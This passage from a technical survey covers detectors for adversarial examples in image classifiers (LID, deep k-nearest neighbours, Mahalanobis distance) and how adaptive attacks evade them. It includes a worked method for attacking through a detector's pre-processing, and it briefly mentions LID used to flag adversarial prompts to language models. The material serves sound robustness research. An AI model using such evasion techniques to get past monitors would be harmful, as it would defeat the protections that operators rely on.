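| CIFAR-10 | second network | Carlini and Wagner | 1.0 |
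| CIFAR-10 | dropout uncertainty | Carlini and Wagner | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | density, ordinary training | Pang and colleagues | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | density, reverse cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues | 3.9 |

The networks and attack settings differ, so small differences in the table mean little. On CIFAR-10, though, reverse cross-entropy tripled the distortion, but it stayed below the level that Carlini and Wagner described as imperceptible. An average change of 3.9 levels is also well within what the standard $L_\infty$ budget of 8 permits.

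Some evidence also suggests that the attack was weaker than it could have been. Pang and colleagues repeated it with a confidence parameter of $\kappa = 5$, so that the adversarial examples would have both high confidence and high density. None of the examples reached the median density, and they concluded that it is difficult to fool both measures at once. But the attack failed just as completely against the network with ordinary training. Clean images commonly have both high confidence and high density, so the two goals are compatible in feature space, and the failure is at least as likely to be due to a poor search as to a strong defence.

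The transfer test has a similar gap. Adversarial examples made on a 32-layer network fooled a 56-layer one less than 15% of the time on CIFAR-10. However, the working version of the adaptive attack set the confidence margin $\kappa$ to 0, while attackers who want transfer normally aim for high confidence.

A later paper with the same first author is relevant to the density score but not to reverse cross-entropy. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied kernel density to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Such a network classifies many adversarial inputs correctly, so they judged each score only by how well it separated the network's mistakes from its correct answers. Kernel density had an AUROC of 61.8% on clean images and 58.8% under an attack with a budget of 8/255, both not far above the 50% expected from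 guessing.

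## Local intrinsic dimensionality and nearest-neighbour detectors

Kernel density depends on how close the training images are to an input, and it can miss differences in how those images are spread around the input. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an ordinary and an adversarial point. Both have 50 close neighbours at a mean distance of 0.19, and both have a kernel density of 0.92. Their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) differs, at about 1.5 for the ordinary point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

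### Estimating dimension from distances

LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. When the radius around a point doubles, the number of data points inside it doubles if the data lie along a line, quadruples if they lie on a flat sheet, and grows by a factor of $2^m$ if they fill $m$ dimensions. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of the input $x$. LID at that distance is the relative growth rate

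$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \frac{r \cdot F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the LID of $x$ is the limit as $r$ shrinks to zero. If $F(r) = c\,r^m$, the formula gives $m$ at every distance. Real data do not follow such a neat law, so LID is usually not a whole number.

A detector has to estimate LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest images in a sample. The estimate follows in four steps:

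1. Assume that $F(r) = c\,r^m$ near $x$. Of the points within distance $r_k$, the share within a smaller distance $r$ is then $(r/r_k)^m$.
2. The ratio $u_i = r_i/r_k$ therefore has the probability density $m\,u_i^{m-1}$.
3. The log-likelihood of all the ratios is $k \log m + (m-1)\sum_i \log u_i$.
4. At the maximum the derivative with respect to $m$ is zero, so $k/m + \sum_i \log u_i = 0$.

Solving for $m$ gives

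$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Levina and Bickel introduced this kind of estimator in 2004. According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), they treated the neighbours as a Poisson process, a model of randomly scattered points. The last ratio is always 1 and carries no information, so strictly the sum should be divided by $k-1$. Dividing by $k$ makes every estimate about 5% too large when $k$ is 20, which does not matter to a detector because the factor is the same for all inputs. Benkő, Stippinger and colleagues tested Levina and Bickel's estimator on synthetic data in *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) and found that its estimates were too low, especially for data with many dimensions, but a detector only needs the estimates to differ between ordinary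 and adversarial inputs.

If an input has four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of their ratios to the largest distance are −0.693, −0.223, −0.105 and 0. Their mean is −0.255, and the estimated LID is the negative reciprocal of this, 3.9. With neighbours at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the mean is −0.044 and the LID is about 23. Nearly equal distances are typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 23 dimensions, a ball with nine tenths of the radius has only 9% of the volume. Because LID depends only on ratios, distances of 5, 8, 9 and 10 also give 3.9, although a density score would be far lower.

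Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high LID because an attack can change every pixel and so move an image in directions in which ordinary images do not vary. This pushes the image just off the low-dimensional surface where it started. Its neighbours therefore come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them does.

### A score for every layer

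Searching the whole training set for neighbours is slow, so Ma and colleagues used random minibatches of 100 ordinary images. They took the 20 nearest as neighbours, or 30 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They computed LID separately in every layer, counting steps such as pooling and dropout as layers, which gave 26 scores per image for their CIFAR-10 network. To combine the scores, they trained a detector as follows:

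1. Make an adversarial version of each image in a minibatch with a known attack, and a noisy version with random noise of the same size.
2. Compute the features of all three versions in each layer, and estimate LID from their distances to the ordinary images in the minibatch.
3. Train a logistic regression on these estimates to separate the adversarial versions from the ordinary and noisy ones.

The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10. Its last column is for an LID detector trained only on the single-step attack.

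| Attack | Density and dropout | LID | LID, trained on single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 70.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Iterative, stops at first error | 81.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Iterative, 50 steps | 98.9% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| Few pixels changed | 88.9% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 93.8% | 98.9% | 93.3% |

LID also beat the combination of density and dropout uncertainty for all five attacks on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, single-layer scores separated adversarial images from the others only in the last, fully connected layers, and most clearly at the softmax output.

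According to the published algorithm, each adversarial image in the test was scored using a minibatch that included its clean original, but a deployed detector would have only unrelated training images for comparison. It is unclear how much this difference affected the results.

### Why the adaptive attack failed

Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector, using an objective modelled on Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density:

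$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \left(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\right).$$

The added term penalises high LID in the layer just before the softmax. Ma and colleagues searched for the constant $c$ between $10^{-3}$ and $10^6$ and attacked 1,000 images. The attack never succeeded against the full detector. When the detector used only the penalised layer, the attack still failed for every MNIST image, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. They concluded that adding LID to the attack's objective did not make detection harder.

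Athalye and colleagues took the same result as evidence that the search had failed. The attack has no perturbation budget, so an attacker could replace a picture of a truck with a clean photograph of a frog, which the classifier would correctly label as a frog and the detector would almost always accept. Inputs that change the classifier's label and pass the detector therefore exist for practically every image, and a success rate of 0% shows only that gradient descent did not find them.

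They traced the failure to the choice of neighbours. At each step the attack computes a gradient from the distances to the current $k$ neighbours, but the move may change which images those are. Rearranging the estimate shows how sensitive it is to such changes:

$$\frac{k}{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)} = (k-1)\log r_k - \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \log r_i.$$

To lower LID, the attack has to increase the right-hand side. With 20 neighbours, the gradient gives a weight of 19 to moving away from the farthest neighbour and a weight of 1 to approaching each of the others. The farthest neighbour therefore has the most influence on the direction of the step, and is also the most likely to drop out of the set of neighbours.

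In the example with distances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, suppose a step increases the last distance to 1.1 and leaves the others unchanged. With the same four neighbours, LID would fall from 23 to 8.6. But if the step also reduces the distance to a fifth image from 1.01 to 0.99, that image replaces the fourth neighbour and LID rises to 27. The gradient at the starting point does not account for this replacement, because the fifth image was not yet among the neighbours.

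This is a form of unintended gradient masking. Kernel density avoids the problem because every training image contributes to the sum and each image's weight changes smoothly with distance. This helps explain why Carlini and Wagner could attack the density score directly. A second weakness of Ma and colleagues' attack on the full detector was that it penalised LID in only one layer, while the detector used scores from every layer.

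### High-confidence examples

Athalye and colleagues did not try to repair the LID gradient. They removed LID from the objective and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the bare classifier, using an attack that minimises the $L_\infty$ distance. They tested them on Ma and colleagues' own detector, trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack, and on another that they trained on a single-step attack. Within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial examples as benign, compared with 98% of clean images. It therefore had a detection rate of 3% at a false positive rate of 2%. (The summary table in the same paper lists an accuracy of 5% at 0.031, which is odd, since a larger budget should not leave the accuracy higher.)

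Ma and colleagues' explanation of high LID suggests why confidence matters. A low-confidence example lies at the decision boundary, where its neighbours are likely to come from more than one class, whereas an example well inside the wrong class can have neighbours mostly from that class, much as an ordinary image does. Detectors based on dropout uncertainty had the same weakness to high-confidence examples.

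Ma and colleagues wrote that they mainly aimed to characterise adversarial examples rather than to offer a pure defence, and they left detection across different attack confidences to future work. Athalye and colleagues report that Ma's group repeated this position in correspondence. This is a fair reply to the charge that they proposed a broken defence, but the result also weakens their characterisation. If an attack that ignores the detector can produce examples with ordinary LID scores, high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks.

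A defender could respond by training the detector on high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this by training a separate detector for each value of the confidence parameter $\kappa$ and testing it on the same attack with the same $\kappa$. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, they found:

| $\kappa$ | AUROC | Detection rate | Detection rate after training on mixed $\kappa$ |
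|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

They give no false positive rates, so the AUROC is easier to interpret. At 83%, it is well above chance, so a detector trained on high-confidence examples can still detect them to some extent. But the defender would have to know which $\kappa$ the attacker will use. Training on a mixture of all five values, with five times as many adversarial examples, halved the detection rate for low-confidence examples and hardly changed it for high-confidence ones. This may be because logistic regression gives each layer's score a single weight, positive or negative, which cannot suit both kinds of example if only the low-confidence ones have unusually high LID in that layer.

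The choice of attack mattered even at low confidence. The elastic-net attack also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At $\kappa = 0$, the detector caught 43% of the examples from one of this attack's two versions, although it had trained on that same attack. Lu and colleagues also made examples on a different network and transferred them to the target network. On MNIST at $\kappa = 40$, the detector caught 31% of the transferred elastic-net examples, and the target network classified fewer than 1% correctly. About 68% therefore both fooled the network and evaded the detector.

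Evasion depends on more than high confidence. The 50-step attack in Ma and colleagues' tests also went far past the decision boundary, yet an LID detector trained only on single-step examples had an AUROC of 91.6% against it. That attack moved images by an average $L_2$ distance of 3.39, while a perturbation within the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015 can move them by at most 0.83. An attack that pushes an image deep into the wrong class with a small change may be harder to detect than one that does so with a large change.

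### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

LID uses the distances to an input's neighbours and ignores their labels. DkNN, the method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), finds the 75 training images closest to the input in each layer, by the angle between feature vectors, and uses only their labels. An image is suspicious if its features resemble those of trucks in the early layers and those of frogs in the last layers. JTLA, a later detector, also tests neighbours layer by layer.

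For each candidate label $j$, DkNN counts the neighbours in all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity $\alpha(x, j)$. DkNN then compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled images held back from training, using their true labels. The share of calibration images with a count at least as high is

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\text{calibration images with nonconformity} \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|\{\text{calibration images}\}|}.$$

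The predicted label is the one with the highest $p_j$, and that value is called the prediction's credibility. Suppose an input to a four-layer network has 300 neighbours, 290 of them labelled "6". The nonconformity of "6" is then 10, and if 300 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the credibility is 0.4. To use DkNN as a detector, the defender rejects inputs with low credibility. A threshold of 0.1 also rejects up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs, if they resemble the calibration set.

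DkNN recovered the correct label for 94.4% of MNIST and 80.5% of SVHN examples under Carlini and Wagner's attack at $\kappa = 0$. Against an iterative attack that pushed inputs further past the decision boundary, it recovered only 16.8% and 17.9%, although most of its mistakes had low credibility.

For an adaptive test, Papernot and McDaniel used the feature-matching method of Sabour and colleagues. They chose a guide image from another class and changed the input until its first-layer features resembled the guide's, expecting the features in later layers to become similar too. The attack changed the prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. They argued that the successful attacks had changed what the images showed, making them either ambiguous to people or actual examples of the new class.

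### A smooth substitute for the vote

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that the input only needs enough neighbours of the wrong class, no matter which images they are. The attacker therefore does not have to match one guide image. However, the neighbours' vote has no useful gradient. A training image counts if its distance from the input is below $\eta$, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, and otherwise does not count. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the vote, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

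They replaced this abrupt switch with a sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-4u})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $F^l$ for the features in layer $l$, the attack minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{l} w_i \cdot \sigma\left(\|F^l(x_i) - F^l(x')\|_2 - \eta_l\right)$$

within the perturbation budget. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a training image of the target class and −1 for one of the original class, so the attack pulls the input towards the target class and away from its own.

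Suppose the threshold is 1 and an image of the target class is at a distance of 1.2. The image has no vote, and under the original rule it contributes no gradient. With the sigmoid, its term in the sum has a slope of 0.86, close to the maximum of 1, so the search pulls the input towards it. For an image at a distance of 1.9, the slope is only 0.10. The search therefore concentrates on images that are close to getting a vote.

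Sitawarin and Wagner used first-layer distances to choose 75 target-class images at the start of the attack, and kept the same images throughout. They also fixed each $\eta_l$ at an average over the training data. These choices keep the objective the same from step to step, whereas the set of neighbours used to compute an LID score can keep changing. The objective only approximates the DkNN, so the attack has to run the real DkNN on an image to check whether it has succeeded.

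On MNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the feature-matching attack reduced DkNN's accuracy from 98.8% on clean images to 88.9%. The new attack reduced it to 17.4%, and to zero with a budget of 0.3. The new attack was not designed to raise credibility, and many of its adversarial images had low credibility. But rejecting images with credibility below 0.1 still let through 28% of the adversarial images at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, and it lowered accuracy on clean images to 91.2%.

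The following year, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack. They replaced the sigmoid with a function that falls in proportion to the squared distance and becomes flat once an image is on the right side of the threshold. They also updated the threshold and the chosen training images every so many steps, and started some searches from real images of a wrong class to avoid getting stuck. They applied the attack to DkNN, to a version that uses only one layer, and to a defence by Dubey and colleagues that looks for neighbours among pooled and compressed features. The table gives the mean $L_2$ perturbation needed on MNIST:

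| Defence | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, one layer | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Dubey and colleagues | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | 2.68 | 2.46 |

For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations of 1.40 against an undefended network and 2.83 against an adversarially trained one. Under the 2019 attack, the defence by Dubey and colleagues seemed to require perturbations 44% larger than the undefended network did, but under the 2020 attack it required smaller perturbations than that network. None of the neighbour-based defences outperformed adversarial training alone, and adding DkNN to an adversarially trained network gave no improvement.

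For a plain nearest-neighbour classifier on pixels with $k=1$, an exact method can compute the smallest perturbation that works. In a test on the digits 3 and 5, the mean smallest perturbation was 2.48. The 2019 attack needed a mean of 3.43, or 39% more, and the 2020 attack needed 2.75, or 11% more. An attack that always succeeds can therefore still overstate robustness, because it may find larger perturbations than necessary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, used another substitute for the vote. They trained a small differentiable network to approximate the output of a nearest-neighbour classifier and used the network's gradients.

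The credibility score withstood attack better than the predictions did. Sitawarin and Wagner modified the 2020 attack to accept only images with a large majority of target-class neighbours. The mean perturbation was 3.39 for a credibility of at least 0.275 and 4.03 for the maximum of 1. Changes this large are clearly visible and partly redraw the digit, so they concluded that credibility might be a good filter on MNIST, though they acknowledged that a better attack could prove them wrong. As with kernel density, a good result on MNIST may not carry over to photographs. Papernot and McDaniel also found that more clean images had low credibility on SVHN and on a set of traffic signs than on MNIST, so a threshold would reject more clean images on those datasets.

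### Neighbour scores in newer models

Researchers still use LID as a sign of attack. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies a version of it to prompts given to language models, and reports an average of 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses LID and the mean distance to the 10 nearest neighbours to protect models such as CLIP, which map images and captions into a shared feature space. In tests on matching images to captions, both scores detected oblivious attacks on CLIP with an AUROC above 96%.

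For the adaptive test, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues subtracted the detector's score, with a fixed weight of 0.1, from the loss that the attack maximises. The attacker and the detector computed the score on different batches of clean images. For the attacks that the mean-distance score had originally caught, its AUROC fell from at least 96% to between 51% and 74%. LID's results were less consistent. Its AUROC fell from 99.4% to 31.6%, which is worse than guessing, in the worst case, on one version of CLIP, but stayed above 70% in most other cases. They describe the detector as robust.

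The two scores differ as one would expect if changing neighbours mislead the search. The mean-distance score uses the 10 smallest distances, so if an attack moves closer to its current neighbours on average, a change of neighbours can only lower the score further. This is not guaranteed for LID, as the example with the fifth image showed. Using a separate batch for the final test does not help, because neighbours in the attacker's own batch can still change between steps.

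In 5 of the 20 comparisons, LID's AUROC was higher under the adaptive attack than under the oblivious one, rising in one case from 74.3% to 89.8%. An attacker who knows the detector could always use the oblivious attack, so this knowledge should never make detection easier. The two tests used different batch sizes and numbers of neighbours for the models concerned, which may explain part of the rise. But the high AUROCs do not establish that LID is robust, especially because the attack used a single fixed weight and differentiated the LID score directly, without a smooth substitute.

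## Mahalanobis distance detectors

Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) both use Euclidean distance, which treats every direction in feature space alike, although ordinary images vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance measures each displacement relative to the spread of ordinary images in that direction, so a small step counts as a long one where they barely vary. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used this distance to build a detector for both adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs, which are images of a kind absent from training, such as house numbers shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Researchers still use it as a baseline for new detectors, as in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) and, for medical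 scans, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### How the detector scores an input

The detector works with an existing classifier and needs only its training images and their labels. In each convolutional layer, Lee and colleagues average the output of every filter over all positions, which leaves one feature per filter. With $f_\ell(x)$ for the features of layer $\ell$, the steps are these:

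1. For each class $c$, average the features of its training images to get the class mean $\mu_{\ell,c}$.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ from these differences. All classes share it.
3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and find the nearest class.
4. Pre-process the input by moving every pixel value by a small amount $\delta$, up or down, in whichever direction reduces that distance. Then measure the distance to the nearest class again.
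5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer, and add up the results with one weight $\alpha_\ell$ per layer.

In symbols, the distance, the pre-processed image and the final score are

$$d_\ell(x) = \min_c\, (f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c})^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = x - \delta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d_\ell(x)), \qquad D(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell(\hat{x}_\ell).$$

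The detector rejects inputs with a high $D(x)$. (Lee and colleagues reverse the sign and call the result a confidence score.) As with LID, the weights come from a logistic regression, so the defender needs examples from some known attack to train it. Lee and colleagues trained it on clean, noisy and adversarial versions of a tenth of the test images.

The defender pre-processes every input with a one-step attack on the detector, which helps because it tends to widen the gap between ordinary and abnormal images. Lee and colleagues measured the effect using a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the abnormal inputs. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 54.5% of the house numbers when it used only the last layer. Adding pre-processing raised this to 92.3%, using all layers without pre-processing raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised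 it to 96.4%.

The shared covariance matrix comes from a theoretical argument. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a common covariance, and let $\beta_c$ be the share of images in class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the features $f$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c\right).$$

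The quadratic term $f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f$ is the same for every class and cancels, leaving an exponent that is linear in the features, as in a softmax layer. Gaussian features therefore lead to a softmax classifier. The converse does not follow, and Lee and colleagues say only that features suited to a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. As supporting evidence, they classified CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class mean and got 94.1% right, compared with 93.6% for the network's own output.

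### Results against oblivious attacks

Lee and colleagues report AUROC on the same network and dataset for their own detector, for LID, and for a combination of kernel density with the network's highest class probability. In the last column, the logistic regression was trained only on single-step examples. The DeepFool attack looks for the nearest decision boundary by treating the classifier as locally linear.

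| Attack | Density and probability | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, trained on single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 81.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Iterative | 82.3% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The gain over LID was largest for Carlini and Wagner's attack, where the results section reports that AUROC rose from 82.2% to 95.8%. The paper's introduction gives almost the same numbers as detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. This looks like a slip, since an AUROC does not determine the detection rate at any particular threshold.

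The Mahalanobis detector's advantage over LID depends on the experiment. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, built on Lee and colleagues' code and got nearly the same result, 83.0% for LID and 95.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. But Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, trained their own 34-layer residual network, generated the examples with different software, and found LID slightly ahead, at 97.8% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their AUROC for the Mahalanobis detector against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 74.4%, while Lee and colleagues had reported 91.8%. Such large differences between two oblivious tests suggest that the experimental settings matter about as much as the choice of score.

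Lee and colleagues' two easiest attacks, one single-step and one iterative, also made large changes. They report an average $L_\infty$ perturbation of about 0.25 for each but don't state the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is eight times the usual budget of 0.031. If the perturbations are in units of the pixels' standard deviation, which is common for such networks, 0.25 corresponds to 0.05 or 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale, still well above the budget.

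### Directions that the classifier ignores

A layer with two features is enough to show both why the detector works and how an attacker can get past it. Suppose ordinary images have a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between them. One class has its mean at (4, 0) and another at (−4, 0), and the classifier uses only the sign of the first feature. An adversarial example lands at (3.5, 0.5). Its squared distance from the nearer mean is

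$$\frac{(3.5-4)^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25.$$

If the features are Gaussian, 95% of ordinary images have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 6.0, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate rejects the example. A detector using Euclidean distance would have missed it, because it is only 0.71 from the mean, about as close as a typical member of the class.

Now the attacker moves the example to (3.5, 0.05). The squared distance falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the detector accepts the example. The class stays the same because the first feature has not changed and the classifier ignores the second. A gradient search would find this move easily. The gradient of the squared distance at the original point is (−1, 100), so a small step against it changes almost only the second feature.

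An attacker controls pixels, not features, and a change to the pixels that lowers the second feature might also disturb the first. Even so, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that real networks resemble the example in one important respect. They rotated the feature space so that each axis is a principal component, which turns the squared distance into a sum with one term per component:

$$d(x) = \sum_{i} \frac{y_i^2}{v_i},$$

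where $y_i$ is the displacement from the mean along component $i$ and $v_i$ is the variance of the training images along it. They then split the 512 components of a CIFAR-10 network's last hidden layer into the first 9, which hold about 70% of the variance, and the remaining 503. (They call the cut arbitrary, but it is a natural one, since ten class means span at most nine dimensions.)

A simple classifier that used only the first 9 components was 94.1% accurate, as accurate as one that used all 512. One that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. For detection, however, the last 503 were more useful than the first 9. In distinguishing SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 93.92% with all the components, 94.05% with the last 503 and 88.09% with the first 9. The class means were also unnecessary, since the distance to a single overall mean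 gave the same AUROC of 93.92%.

Ignoring the classes also usually made little difference to detecting adversarial examples. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on the residual network, using all layers and pre-processing, the AUROC was 95.9% for the original score, 95.8% for distances to a single mean, and 95.3% when those distances left out the first 9 components. The main exception was DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where ignoring the classes reduced the AUROC from 85.3% to 73.5%.

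Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the detector works for a different reason than its designers gave. It is a stronger version of the test on the last principal components, which Li and Li had abandoned as too easy to evade, and the same objection applies to the Mahalanobis score. But Kamoi and Kobayashi did not test this objection with an attack, and their analysis of single components covers only the last hidden layer. A direction with little variance in an earlier layer can still affect the network's output, because later layers may amplify it.

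### The designers' own adaptive test

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues gave an attacker the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and searched for an image $x_g$ that minimises the distance to the mean of a target class $c$:

$$\min_{x_g}\ (f(x_g)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x_g)-\mu_c).$$

One version of the attack used only the last hidden layer, and the other used the output of every residual block. Both produced what Lee and colleagues call garbage images, which looked like random noise but were assigned to the target class by the network. The detector separated these images from ordinary test images better than did LID and two methods based on class probabilities. Lee and colleagues concluded that their method was robust to the attacks.

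The objective has no original image or perturbation budget, so it does not describe an adversarial example in the usual sense. An attacker who wants a truck classified as a frog starts from a photograph whose features are already those of an ordinary image, and must keep them ordinary while changing the class. The garbage images had to acquire ordinary features in every layer, with no constraint keeping them near a real photograph.

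Athalye and colleagues' objection to the failed attack on LID also applies here. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, almost any clean photograph of the target class would succeed, so solutions existed and the search missed them. The version that used only the last hidden layer may also have failed for a simpler reason, since it did nothing to control the other layers' scores.

The objective also aims for a distance of zero, which is itself unusual. On the training data, the average squared distance from an image to its own class mean equals the number of features, because the same data determine the covariance. For a layer with 512 features, an ordinary image therefore has a squared distance of roughly 512. Carlini and Wagner had avoided this mistake when attacking the kernel density detector by stopping the search once the density reached the training median.

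Lee and colleagues remark that pre-processing was especially useful against the garbage images. One likely reason is that the attack minimised the distance computed without pre-processing. The pre-processing step uses the sign of the gradient, so it moves every pixel value by the full $\delta$, however small the gradient is. An image at the bottom of a narrow minimum can therefore end up much farther from the class mean, while an ordinary image on a gentle slope moves closer.

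### Attacking through the pre-processing

An attacker who knows about the pre-processing can include it in the search. It looks like an obstacle because it contains a sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. That property actually makes the calculation easier. As long as no sign flips, the shift $-\delta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d_\ell(x))$ is a constant, so moving $x$ by a small amount moves $\hat{x}_\ell$ by the same amount. The gradient of the distance after pre-processing is then just the ordinary gradient of the distance, evaluated at $\hat{x}_\ell$ instead of $x$. One step of an attack on the whole detector could go as follows:

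1. In each layer, compute the gradient of the distance to the mean of the target class and use its signs to form $\hat{x}_\ell$.
2. Hold that shift fixed and compute the gradient of the distance at $\hat{x}_\ell$.
3. Add up the layers' gradients with the detector's own weights $\alpha_\ell$, unless the total score is already below the threshold.
4. Combine the result with the gradient of the classifier's loss, take a step, and clip the image to the perturbation budget.

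This takes two backward passes per layer instead of one. Using the target class throughout avoids the kind of switching between neighbours that spoiled the attack on LID. It is also safe if all the weights are positive, because the distance to the nearest class is never larger than the distance to the target class.

The remaining difficulty is that the shift jumps whenever a sign flips, which happens most often where the gradient is close to zero. An attacker can replace the sign with a smooth function during the search, then check the final image against the real detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* uses a related method, straight-through gradients, against defences that compress images as JPEG files. The forward pass applies the real compression, and the backward pass treats it as leaving the image unchanged.

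### Disguising out-of-distribution images

Two studies directly attacked the Mahalanobis score when it was used to detect out-of-distribution inputs rather than adversarial ones. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) used a large vision transformer trained to classify CIFAR-100 images. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance in the transformer's last hidden layer to distinguish these images from CIFAR-10 images, which look similar but show different classes. Its AUROC was 97.98%, compared with about 96% for people.

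Fort lowered the distance scores of 128 CIFAR-10 images using 30 gradient steps. One aeroplane image's score fell from about 2,800 to about 600, while typical CIFAR-100 images score around 1,000. He also attacked the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant from earlier work he had taken part in. This variant subtracts the distance $d_0$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, so the score becomes $\min_c (d_c - d_0)$. The subtraction cancels much of what the classes have in common.

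Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested both scores with a larger attack budget. They used a vision transformer with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and took out-of-distribution images from eight other datasets. The table gives the AUROC before and after an attack on only the out-of-distribution images.

| Test | $L_\infty$ budget | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
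|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, CIFAR-10 images at 384 × 384 | 1/255 | 98.0% → 41.3% | 97.1% → 71.8% |
| Fort, CIFAR-10 images at 32 × 32 | 1/255 | 98.0% → 93.1% | 97.1% → 90.1% |
| Fort, SVHN images at 384 × 384 | 1/255 | 99.4% → 34.5% | 97.2% → 43.2% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, eight datasets | 8/255 | 99.5% → 49.5% | 95.1% → 44.6% |

Resolution accounts for much of the drop in AUROC in Fort's test. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so the software first enlarges the small CIFAR photographs. In the first row, the attack changed the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many values as the original. When it could change only the original 32 × 32 pixels, the AUROC fell by just 5 to 7 points. An attacker who has to submit a small image would therefore need a budget larger than 1/255, and the usual budget is 8/255.

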